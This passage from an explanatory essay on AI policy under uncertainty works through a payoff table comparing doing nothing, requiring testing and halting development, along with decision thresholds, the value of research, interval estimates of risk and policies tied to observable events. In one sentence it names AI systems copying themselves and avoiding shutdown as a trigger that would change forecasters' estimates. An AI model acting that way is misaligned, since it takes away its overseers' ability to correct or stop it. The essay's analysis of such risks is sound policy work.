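| Do nothing | 1.2 | 200 |
| Require testing | 1.18 | 180.1 |
| Halt development | 50.24 | 90 |

Testing is better than doing nothing in both columns, so sceptics and those who are concerned could agree on it without settling their argument. If it also prevented enough ordinary software faults to cover its cost, it would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. But at a risk of 20%, the loss under testing is twice the loss under a halt. A government that wanted to limit its worst mistake would choose the halt, which is at most 49 units worse than the best policy, whereas testing could be 90 units worse. If a halt cost 100 units instead of 50, the same rule would favour testing.

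Officials can also calculate the probability at which their choice would change. With the original costs, testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and a halt is better than testing if the risk is above about 7%. They then only have to decide whether the risk is above or below 7%. This is easier than agreeing on a number, though people who put the risk at 0.12% and at 20% would still disagree.

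The threshold also determines which research is worth funding. Suppose officials put the risk at 10%, and a study is equally likely to move them to 2% or 18%. At 2% they would choose testing and avoid an unnecessary halt, so the study is worth about 18 units, ignoring any harm from the delay. A study that could move them only from 20% to 19% or 21% is worth nothing for this decision, because they would choose a halt either way. The 2023 study ranked its cruxes by how far they would shift people's beliefs, so a government would have to check separately whether they could change its choice.

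These calculations need a limit on how bad the catastrophe is. Some people count the loss of every future generation, which makes the harm so large that both thresholds fall almost to zero and nearly any precaution seems justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

The effects of the policies are as hard to estimate as the risk. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an asteroid's path provides a clear baseline for what will happen if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. Nobody knows how much a testing law would add to those efforts, and the tenth in the example is a guess.

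CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single probability with two numbers. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six (the belief) and at most four in six (the plausibility). The gap between the two numbers reflects how much is unknown. This is a more honest description of AI risk than a single figure of 5%, but if the belief is below 7% and the plausibility is above it, officials still have to decide which to act on.

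Governments could instead tie a policy to something observable. Both groups in the 2023 study said they would change their estimates if evaluators found AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A government could announce in advance what it would require of developers if that happened, and neither group would have to accept the other's probability first. The triggering event would need to be defined carefully. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.
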